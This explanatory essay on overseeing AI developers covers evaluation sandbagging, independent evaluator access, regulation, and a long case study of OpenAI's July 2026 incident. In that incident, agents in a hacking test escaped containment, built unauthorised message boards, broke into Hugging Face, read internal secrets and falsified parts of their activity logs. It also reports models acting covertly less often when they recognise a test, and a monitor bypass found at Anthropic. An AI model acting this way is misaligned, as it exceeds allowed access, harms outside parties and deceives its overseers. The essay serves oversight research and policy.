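Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 12 of 50 hacking tasks, or 24%, and an independent evaluator finds that it can complete 27 of 50, or 54%. (These figures are invented.) A standard calculation shows whether luck could plausibly explain the difference. Together, the two teams saw 39 successes in 100 attempts. If the model's true success rate was 39% for both of them, the typical random difference between two such scores, called the standard error, would be:

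√(0.39 × 0.61 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.098

The actual difference is 0.30, which is about 3.1 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about once in 500 comparisons.

This assumes that each team drew its tasks independently from the same pool. If both used the same 50 tasks, they should compare the results task by task. The evaluator must also say how many scores it compared. Reporting only the largest of 40 gaps would be the same mistake as a developer publishing only its best result. With 40 comparisons, the chance of finding at least one gap this large by luck is about 8%.

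Even if luck is unlikely to explain the gap, its cause is still unknown. The developer may have given the model one attempt at each task and the evaluator three. If each attempt independently had a 24% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three would be 1 − 0.76³, or about 56%. The model would then be expected to solve about 28 of the 50 tasks, which would explain the whole gap. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a model that fails a very hard task once is likely to fail it again.

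The evaluator can test this by repeating the developer's set-up. If the model then completes about 12 tasks, the set-up explains the gap, and the overseer can ask why the developer chose it. If the model still completes about 27, the two teams may have tested different versions, or the developer's report may be wrong.

The overseer can't infer a motive from any of these results without knowing what the developer's staff had seen before the official run. If an engineer wrote that the model could complete 26 tasks and a manager then asked for a weaker test, their messages would be as damaging as Volkswagen's emails. If the engineers asked for a larger budget and the manager refused, the record would be ambiguous. Without such records, the gap's likelihood ratio is probably not far below 1, because sincere developers also run weak tests.

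While it waits for an answer, the overseer can use the evaluator's 54% when deciding which safeguards the model needs, since the model has shown that it can complete those tasks.

### No proven case in AI

No court, regulator or evaluator appears to have shown publicly that an AI developer has sandbagged an evaluation. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* describes one real case, Volkswagen's, and uses an imaginary company for its AI examples.

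This is only weak evidence that sandbagging hasn't happened. Reuel and colleagues found that most published test results come from a single party, so there is usually no second score to reveal a gap. Volkswagen had been selling its rigged diesels in America for more than five years before anyone published the road tests, even though the EPA had its own laboratory and the legal power to demand information. An overseer that finds an unexplained gap at an AI developer should call it an unexplained gap, and use the word "sandbagging" only if it has evidence of what the developer knew.

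### Elicitation duties and evaluator access

The EU code reduces the need to judge motive by making good elicitation a commitment. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, and must minimise the risk that a test misses an ability or that the model hides one. Their elicitation must be at least as skilled as that of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also test the model the way customers will use it, so a developer that plans to sell a model with coding tools can't test it without them. A developer that tests badly breaks this commitment whether it did so deliberately or to save money. Developers that haven't signed the code can show compliance with the law in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), so an overseer would have to judge their methods separately.

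Evaluators also need to be able to find what a weak test missed. Under the code, independent evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. They should also get relevant earlier test results, enough computing power to repeat their runs, and engineering help to find software faults or refusals that lower the score. The developer may not store or analyse their tests without permission.

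The code gives this access only "as appropriate", which leaves room for argument. Charnock and colleagues try to make the term more precise by describing three levels:

- **Black-box access:** evaluators can question the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how the developer built and tested it.
- **Grey-box access:** they can also see some of the model's internal workings, and they get substantial information.
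- **White-box access:** they can examine the model fully and train it further, with comprehensive information.

The paper considers grey-box access the current state of the art and suggests it for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. Evaluators with only black-box access may find it hard to tell a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't try, although being able to read the model's reasoning helps.

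Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that evaluators now need more than ordinary access because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In a joint project, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of a model called o3. When they removed its thoughts about being in a test, the rate at which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with ordinary access can't run this experiment because they can't edit a model's reasoning. Models may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases with its Mythos Preview model, which mentioned its suspicion in only 0.8% of cases.

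This evidence is about models that behave differently in tests, not dishonest developers, and Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends. But one of Apollo's proposals would also make developer sandbagging harder to excuse. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent of any special model version or tool that the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. A developer whose score was far below the evaluators' could then no longer blame unequal access, and would have to explain how it had run its own test.

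## One course of conduct read as a whole: OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It ran them as *agents*, copies of a model that work through long tasks with software tools, in a test environment designed to keep them off the internet. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They left one another messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had not intended any of this. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and about 700 in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

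OpenAI then dealt with its victim, the public, outside investigators and regulators within a few weeks, and much of what it did is on record. The case is therefore well suited to the courts' method of judging a course of conduct as a whole.

### From the first warnings to the public reports

Most of these dates come from the 37-page technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
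|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that OpenAI need not stop the test |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software store. OpenAI rebuilds it and tells the supplier about the flaw |
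| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacts the company and tells it that the two incidents are probably connected |
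| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and related models |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms with METR for an outside investigation |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the message boards at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the event. But OpenAI had received several warnings that its agents were misbehaving. The responders on 27 June already knew that agents were using a message board, yet OpenAI writes that the board's existence was still not apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response in early July.

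The company admitted that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. It estimated that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### The terms of the outside investigation

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credit to run OpenAI's models on the evidence.

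OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

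The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators therefore examined the agents' conduct but not OpenAI's. Their findings can't show whether the company was at fault, but how OpenAI treated them is evidence about its good faith.

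The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, and added about 200 when the investigators asked for more. In their first draft, on 1 August, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the evidence was. OpenAI invited them back, and they proposed a much broader set of data but offered to continue without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose that option, saying it would need much more time to assemble everything.

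During the second visit, the investigators checked how much they were missing by looking for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, confirmed that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the investigators back again. This time it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, chosen by a simple search that they could understand and verify. They could then identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages. The additional material also showed that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7% of the transcripts, a new and embarrassing finding.

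The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. To get through the transcripts, some of which ran to millions of words, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found no case of Sol lying to them but could not rule out that it had.

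OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe each cut. A statement at the front of the report would have disclosed any important disagreement they could not resolve. It instead confirms that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

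METR depends on good relationships with developers, and Wijk and colleagues did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They disclosed that these concerns affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but said they stood by their conclusions.

Shortly before the agreement, METR published a list of what investigators need after an incident like this, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. Readers can judge what OpenAI granted against that list.

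| What METR wanted | What OpenAI granted |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

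METR had also acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The investigation OpenAI allowed was a good one of the narrower kind.

### Regulators and lawmakers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, two days before the reports came out. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, says they went to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also hacked outside organisations.

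Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, reports that the Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. These requests may have been part of the August batch or come later. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Uuk reports that the Commission was questioning both companies in November.

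An insufficient set of documents is weak evidence of bad faith. The Office's enforcement powers were new, and a sincere company could easily have misjudged how much detail officials wanted. The answers to the formal requests will reveal more, because the Office has now told the companies what it wants to know and can fine them for misleading replies.

All of this assumes that the AI Act covers the incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute this. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. One complication is that OpenAI never intended to release the research model, while GPT-5.6 Sol is on the market. If every agent had run on the research model, rules written for models that companies sell would be harder to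 apply.

OpenAI can argue in good faith that the Act doesn't apply, as long as it says so openly. It would be acting in bad faith if it privately relied on that argument to omit information and let the Office think its answers were complete.

In the United States, state attorneys general have made inquiries, and OpenAI has called for California to strengthen SB 53. As KQED pointed out in July, the law doesn't require companies to report incidents in the kind of safety test that went wrong here. OpenAI's call would be strong evidence of good faith if the company backed specific wording that would have forced it to report in July. General support for a stronger law commits OpenAI to little, and such a law would also bind its competitors.

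### The sincere reading and the strategic reading

On the sincere reading, OpenAI was careless before the attack and honest after it. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public the next day. It gave up a valuable research model. Within eight days of the public announcement, it had agreed to let outsiders read its agents' private reasoning. When they complained that the evidence was incomplete, it checked, found they were right and gave them more. It then published a report describing many of its own mistakes. It kept the investigation narrow because its engineers were still rebuilding their systems and the transcripts contained trade secrets.

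On the strategic reading, OpenAI admitted what Hugging Face was about to discover and kept control of everything else. It invited investigators to study its agents' behaviour, which was fascinating and which it could blame on a badly designed test, but not its managers' decisions, which might have been more damaging. It could edit what the investigators published, and it restricted access to the main model. It could point to an independent investigation whenever anyone asked whether it had been open, although no outsider had examined how it handled the warnings in May and June.

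Both readings fit the basic facts, so the overseer has to look at the details that one of them explains better.

### Whether OpenAI acted only because outsiders knew

The experts who advised the International Criminal Court's prosecutor treated it as a bad sign when a state investigates only after an outsider intervenes. OpenAI publicly announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, and its investigators had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems in their evidence. They would probably have identified OpenAI soon, so a strategic company would have had good reason to confess quickly. The announcement therefore does little to show whether OpenAI was acting in good faith or strategically.

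The order of events on 20 July is more informative. According to OpenAI, its staff found the stolen credentials and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face told them only after this that OpenAI's address had appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation. If that is right, OpenAI made contact before it knew how close it was to being caught. A company acting strategically might have spent a few days getting legal advice first.

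The call on 17 July looks more suspicious. OpenAI already knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of its internal systems two weeks earlier. The day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI called it as a worried customer. A company that suspected its own agents might have made the same call to find out how much Hugging Face knew.

But OpenAI left its agents running for two more days. On 19 July the agents broke further into the company's own systems and read 956 entries from a store of passwords and other secrets. If OpenAI's security leaders had suspected on 17 July that the agents were attacking outsiders, they would have had both sincere and selfish reasons to stop them immediately. The delay is embarrassing, but good evidence that the people in charge did not yet know. It doesn't rule out that a more junior employee knew.

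### What OpenAI volunteered and what it left out

American prosecutors expect a cooperating company to disclose the relevant facts without being asked. OpenAI did this to a considerable extent. It disclosed that on-call staff had decided on 27 June to let the test continue and that agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, both of which outsiders would have had trouble discovering. It also disclosed that it had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour in training. During one training run, its reviews found that the model increasingly probed systems it should not have touched.

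OpenAI also disclosed that the agents of 19 July ran on a model from the same family as Astra, which it was preparing to release. A company concerned only with its image could have called that model an internal prototype and said no more. These disclosures are the best evidence that OpenAI was sincere.

Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt given to the agents, and that OpenAI did not answer her question about it. Hugging Face's report was a little shorter but contained code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost entirely prose. These omissions fit both readings. Wijk and colleagues did describe the instructions in outline, including a warning that agents would fail if they used any method except the intended one, so the full prompt probably did not contain a reckless order.

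Two of OpenAI's statements deserve more attention because they flatter the company and fit poorly with other evidence. In one, the company describes the incident as an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". But several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had generally tended to build unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI's report also describes message boards in May, so the company didn't hide the facts, but it drew a comforting conclusion from them, as sincere companies often do too.

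The other statement is about the agents' attempts to falsify their records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Yet Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts with clear signs of falsified output, and OpenAI had received a draft containing their findings a week before publication. Both claims can be true if the monitors read different logs from the ones in the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were also small, obvious tests. But someone who read only OpenAI's report would conclude that its records were intact, so an overseer should ask the company which logs it meant.

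### How OpenAI treated its observers

One visit would have been enough if OpenAI had only wanted to say it had invited METR in, but it invited the investigators back. At first it also accepted their offer to publish with a warning about missing data, and it could have left the matter there, since few readers study the limitations of a 91-page report. After the second visit it changed course, confirmed that the transcripts it had selected covered less than a third of the activity, and supplied most of the rest. This also protected OpenAI, because a published warning that 70% of the evidence was missing would have looked terrible. Still, supplying the additional transcripts risked further embarrassment, and the investigators soon found something embarrassing in them.

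The limits on scope point in the other direction. A sincere company had reasons to keep its network defences out of the investigation, since a detailed account of them could help another attacker. Excluding the way staff had responded to the earlier warnings is harder to justify on security grounds, because an outsider could have interviewed the on-call staff about 27 June without learning anything useful to a hacker. Time pressure is a better explanation for the first visit, which was to last only two days, but by the third visit OpenAI had found time for four more days and the questions had not changed.

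OpenAI said it did not let the investigators run the research model because even its own researchers had no access. An overseer can check this in the access records. The explanation is believable, since switching off a model that has just attacked another company is an obvious precaution. But OpenAI still has the model in restricted storage, so it would need a new reason to refuse if an evaluator now offered to study the model on an isolated computer at OpenAI's premises.

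### How far up the inquiry went

The criminal court's advisers also listed investigations that stop at junior staff as a warning sign. OpenAI's report attributes the decision of 27 June to on-call response staff and says that leaders were unaware of the message board in early July. The report doesn't identify who approved restarting the hacking tests on 7 July, one day after the company had replaced a system that agents had taken over. The decision to restart mattered more than the June decision because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from the tests that followed.

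The report was mainly technical, and OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. A sincere company might well want to finish that review before describing who decided what. But OpenAI gave no date for the results and did not promise to publish them. If the review never appears, or appears without an account of the restart, that will be evidence for the strategic reading.

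### Conduct that fits both readings

Much of the rest has a likelihood ratio close to 1. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement that can help a company claim legal privilege over the firm's work. Almost any well-advised company would have done the same. OpenAI's long list of repairs is welcome, but it would have needed most of them even if it cared nothing for oversight, because agents had just broken into its own systems. METR's praise for OpenAI's openness is also weak evidence, because the investigators wrote about needing good relationships with developers.

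The shutdown of the research model probably belongs here too. OpenAI lost research time and stopped a dangerous model, but the shutdown also reduced the company's legal exposure and kept the model away from outsiders.

### Putting the evidence together

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how the two strongest pieces of evidence combine. Suppose an overseer starts out 60% confident that OpenAI is sincere. It estimates that 50% of sincere developers and 20% of strategic ones would volunteer damaging facts like those in OpenAI's report, a ratio of 2.5, and that 40% of sincere developers and 70% of strategic ones would keep their own decisions out of an outside investigation, a ratio of about 0.57. Its confidence would rise to 79% if it counted only the disclosures, fall to 46% if it counted only the limits on the investigation's scope, and rise to 68% if it counted both.

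Even that figure may be too high, because the two acts may not be independent. A strategic developer that has kept outsiders from writing about its decisions has more reason to publish its own version, in which it can choose the wording. The public record still slightly favours the sincere reading, at least for OpenAI's conduct after 19 July. It is much weaker evidence about whether managers ignored the earlier warnings.

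Certain records would tell the overseer far more than another public statement could.

| Missing record | What the sincere reading predicts | What the strategic reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Internal messages from 16 to 20 July | Nobody links Hugging Face's announcement to the tests until 20 July | Someone does, and OpenAI uses its call on 17 July to learn what Hugging Face knows |
| Reports from the team that saw the message board in May | The team's managers did not understand how serious it was | They understood, and OpenAI later left this out of its account |
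| The approval to restart tests on 7 July | Whoever gave it believed the repairs had solved the problem | They knew the agents might escape again and put the schedule first |
| Drafts of the agreement with METR | Both sides dropped questions to save time | METR asked to examine OpenAI's response and the company refused |
| The documents OpenAI volunteered to the AI Office | They include bad news but lack detail that officials needed | They repeat what was already public |

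The AI Office already has the volunteered documents. If the Act covers the incident, the Office can request the internal messages and the restart approval by name and date, which would make it hard for OpenAI to claim it misunderstood the request. The Office also has a whistleblower channel, so an employee who knows that an answer is incomplete can report that directly.

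## Whether oversight should depend on judging good faith

An overseer that thinks a developer is probably sincere might inspect it less, or inspect it as closely as before but punish its mistakes more lightly. Regulators of aircraft makers, factories and nursing homes have tried both, and their experience suggests that lighter punishment is the safer choice.

### The argument for trusting some developers more

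The case for adjusting oversight to a developer's good faith has four premises:

1. Overseers can't inspect everything.
2. Developers differ in how sincerely they cooperate.
3. Their conduct reveals some of the difference.
4. A willing developer becomes less willing if an overseer treats it as a suspect.

If all four are true, an overseer gets more safety from the same staff by scrutinizing sincere developers less and the others more.

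Inspectors are scarce. The unit within the AI Office that enforces the rules on general-purpose models had only about 40 staff in September 2026. Developers probably differ in sincerity, but they face much the same pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a petition by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, who wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". If competition determines most of what developers do, knowing how sincere they are is less useful for predicting their behavior.

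Conduct also provides too little evidence of good faith to support the argument. OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face break-in is unusually well documented, yet in the rough calculation it raised an overseer's confidence only from 60% to 68%.

Some evidence suggests that suspicion makes companies less willing to cooperate. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued in *Going by the Book* (1982) that inspectors who enforce every rule rigidly teach companies to resist them and to share no more than the law requires. In the 1990s Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied Australian nursing homes and found that homes whose managers felt trusted by inspectors tended to comply better at the next inspection. Trust may have caused the improvement, or inspectors may have trusted the managers who already meant to improve.

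### Responsive regulation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the best-known version of this approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They proposed that regulators start with persuasion and escalate only if it fails. Their pyramid of options has persuasion at the wide base, then warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and finally the suspension or loss of a licence. A regulator moves up when a company evades the rules and back down when it complies.

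The theory borrows from game theory. A regulator that meets the same company many times can cooperate first, punish any evasion it detects, and forgive once the company complies again. Suppose a company gains 3 by evading a rule and loses 5 if it is penalized. (These figures are invented, like the others in this section's calculations.) The company ends up losing 2 if the regulator always detects evasion, but gains 0.5 on average if the regulator detects it only half the time, because the expected penalty falls to 2.5.

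Under this approach the regulator responds to what a company does, so it doesn't have to know the company's motives at the start. But it does have to notice evasion, and it needs severe penalties in reserve so that companies take its attempts at persuasion seriously. The EU's powers form a rough pyramid, from requests for information up to fines and the recall of a model. An independent evaluator has hardly any of these powers. If persuasion fails, it can only publish its complaint or leave.

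Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that regulators and companies would grow too close. They wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and take part in negotiations. In AI, groups like the Midas Project already look for breaches, but they have to work from published documents.

### Sparing penalties for the willing and able

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has applied a similar idea since 2015. Under its compliance programme, an inspector who finds a violation considers whether the pilot or company is "willing and able" to comply. Suppose an airline misses a maintenance check because its manual is unclear. If it admits the lapse and rewrites the manual, the FAA can close the case without a penalty. Reckless and intentional violations still lead to enforcement, and refusing to fix the problem can too.

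A developer's ability to cooperate matters as much as its willingness. A developer that promptly admits losing an incident's logs is willing to cooperate but unable to provide the records. An AI overseer could waive the fine for losing them but still require the developer to store logs properly, and set a date to check that the storage works.

The programme relaxes the punishment but still requires the airline to correct the problem. It is less clear how well this works. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had not evaluated whether the programme was meeting its goals.

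Better evidence comes from *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), in which Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some sites had committed to finding and correcting their own violations, and Short and Toffel wanted to know which ones followed through.

Sites were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, or if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Sites with poor compliance records were much less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on companies' own sense of obligation but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

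These findings support part of the case for trust. Threatening a willing company may weaken its commitment, but watching it closely seems to strengthen that commitment. An overseer can therefore be friendly towards a developer and still check its work. The study was observational, so unmeasured differences between the sites may explain part of the result. Air pollution is also easier to measure than most of what AI overseers worry about.

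### The Boeing 737 MAX

American law lets the FAA delegate much of the work of approving an aircraft to the manufacturer's employees. The FAA relied heavily on this arrangement when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

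In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training airline pilots would need. They had learned in 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed, but didn't tell the group. The group then left MCAS out of its report, so airline pilots' manuals and training didn't cover it. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022, which again shows how hard it is to trace a company's deception to a person.

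The Boeing employees who did the FAA's work inside the company also had divided loyalties. In a 2016 survey, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, according to results that a House of Representatives committee later published.

The FAA delegated work to Boeing largely because, like AI overseers, it lacked the staff and expertise to do everything itself. It had not assessed whether Boeing was sincere. The result was the same as if it had misjudged Boeing's motives, because nobody independent examined the change to MCAS closely enough.

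After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing and FAA inspectors issue the certificates in alternate weeks. This is a good way to restore trust, because the FAA can compare its own inspectors' findings with Boeing's.

### Why a judgement of good faith may not last

Even a correct judgement about a developer can go out of date when new managers arrive, investors want returns or a rival releases a better model. Anthropic softened its promise to pause dangerous development in February 2026 and listed its shares in November. An overseer that had judged the company in 2025 would need to do so again, although neither event proves that its motives changed. If a sincere developer has a 10% chance of becoming strategic in any year, an overseer that is 95% confident today should be only about 86% confident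 a year from now, even if nothing visible happens.

Politics can also influence judgements of good faith. Officials may find a domestic company more sincere than a foreign one, or a friendly chief executive more sincere than a critic of the government. American presidents appoint the members of the National Labor Relations Board, and its majority changed parties between its two opposite rulings on the George Washington University Hospital. Both panels may have been honest, but a test with no fixed weights lets each official give more weight to the facts that fit their own views.

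Escalating step by step is also risky when the first failure could be a disaster. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky warned in *Smart Regulation* (1998) that a gradual response is unsuitable if the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible. A regulator can punish a factory for one spill and prevent the next, but if a developer's first serious deception lets someone release a pathogen, tougher enforcement afterward may be of little use.

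### When checking pays

A simple rule shows how much depends on the size of the possible loss. Checking is worthwhile when

chance of bad faith × chance of catching it × loss > cost of the check

Suppose the loss would be 1,000 (in millions of dollars, for example), and a check costs 10 and catches bad faith 80% of the time. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of bad faith is above 10 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000), or 1.25%. In the table, only the loss changes.

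| Possible loss | Checking pays if the chance of bad faith is above |
|---|---|
| 20 | 62.5% |
| 100 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.25% |
| 10,000 | 0.125% |

An overseer's opinion of a developer can make a difference in the first row, because a reasonable estimate could fall on either side of the 62.5% threshold. It almost never can in the third row, because even an overseer that is 68% confident a developer is sincere thinks there is a 32% chance of bad faith, which is more than 25 times that row's threshold.

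Very few developers could earn an exemption in that row. Raising an overseer's confidence from 60% to 98.75% would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 53. In the earlier example, volunteering a damaging result that nobody could have discovered had a ratio of 5. Two independent acts of that kind would give only 25, so the developer would need three.

The rule leaves out several things, some of which are reasons for more trust. It assumes that bad faith always leads to the loss, but a strategic developer's model may be harmless. If only one case of bad faith in 20 would cause the loss, the threshold rises from 1.25% to 25%. Inspection may also offend a sincere developer and discourage it from volunteering information. If that costs the overseer a further 30, the original 1.25% threshold rises to 5%.

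Honest mistakes, however, favor checking. Suppose that 2% of sincere developers overlook a danger that would cause the full loss, and that a check would also catch 80% of these mistakes. The check then prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000, or 16, which is more than it costs, so it is worth doing even if the overseer is certain that the developer is sincere. An overseer can use this argument to justify checking everyone without questioning anyone's character.

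An overseer with too few staff may have to choose between worthwhile checks. It should then compare how much expected loss each one would prevent. If a check prevents 80% of the expected loss, checking a developer with a 10% chance of bad faith and a possible loss of 1,000 prevents 80, while checking one with a 40% chance and a possible loss of 100 prevents 32. In this example, the overseer should check the more trustworthy developer first, because its models could do more damage.

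The detection rate also matters, and a strategic developer will try to lower it. If good concealment cuts the rate from 80% to 10%, each check saves an eighth as much. An overseer can raise the rate again by examining the company from the inside.

### Embedded assessments

In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators work inside a developer and have access to its systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who see only the finished model also can't tell whether the company's monitoring works or what staff do when an alarm goes off.

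METR did the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One researcher spent three weeks trying to get past the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. The researcher found that changing a single setting could make the monitoring system mislabel an agent's activity, so that people would be much less likely to check it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found that a bug had left some agents' assistants unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. A second assessment was the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

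Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, set out how developers and evaluators could make these visits routine. Several of their proposals would also make a developer's conduct easier to interpret:

- **Access:** evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. The developer grants requests for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it tells the evaluators that reason.
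- **Redactions:** the developer can remove sensitive information but not a finding that merely embarrasses it. The evaluators control the text and say whether any cut affects their conclusions.
- **Follow-up:** the developer publishes which recommendations it will adopt, when, and why it rejects the others. It then reports its progress.

A log of refusals would be particularly useful. Suppose two developers each receive 60 requests in three months. One refuses three, cites a security risk each time and offers a supervised alternative. The other refuses 20 and marks them all "out of scope". An overseer can learn more from these logs than from what the developers say about transparency. The overseer can also test the reasons given, for example by asking whether employees in similar jobs can see the material.

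Evaluators could also visit without warning, as nuclear, drug and food inspectors do. Charnock and colleagues think this would show evaluators normal working conditions instead of ones prepared for the visit. But a developer needs time to vet visitors and arrange supervision, and a surprise visit might interrupt a large training run. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence instead, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

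Placing inspectors permanently at every company partly addresses the worry about treating willing companies as suspects, because suspicion is more insulting when an overseer singles out one company. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant, so no operator has reason to take their arrival as an accusation.

Assessments place a considerable burden on developers, who have to provide staff, equipment and supervision and risk leaks of trade secrets. What evaluators write may also become evidence in a lawsuit. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal judge ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. While assessments remain voluntary, only developers that agree to them take these risks.

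Qualified evaluators are also scarce, so each one who moves into a developer's office leaves other work undone. Evaluators who stay for years may become friends with the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, having their coworkers outside the company review their findings, and making them wait before taking a job with a developer.

### From promises to pilots

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with desks, company laptops and ongoing access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which did not commit them to anything.

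Anthropic began the following month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require cuts to certain sensitive findings.

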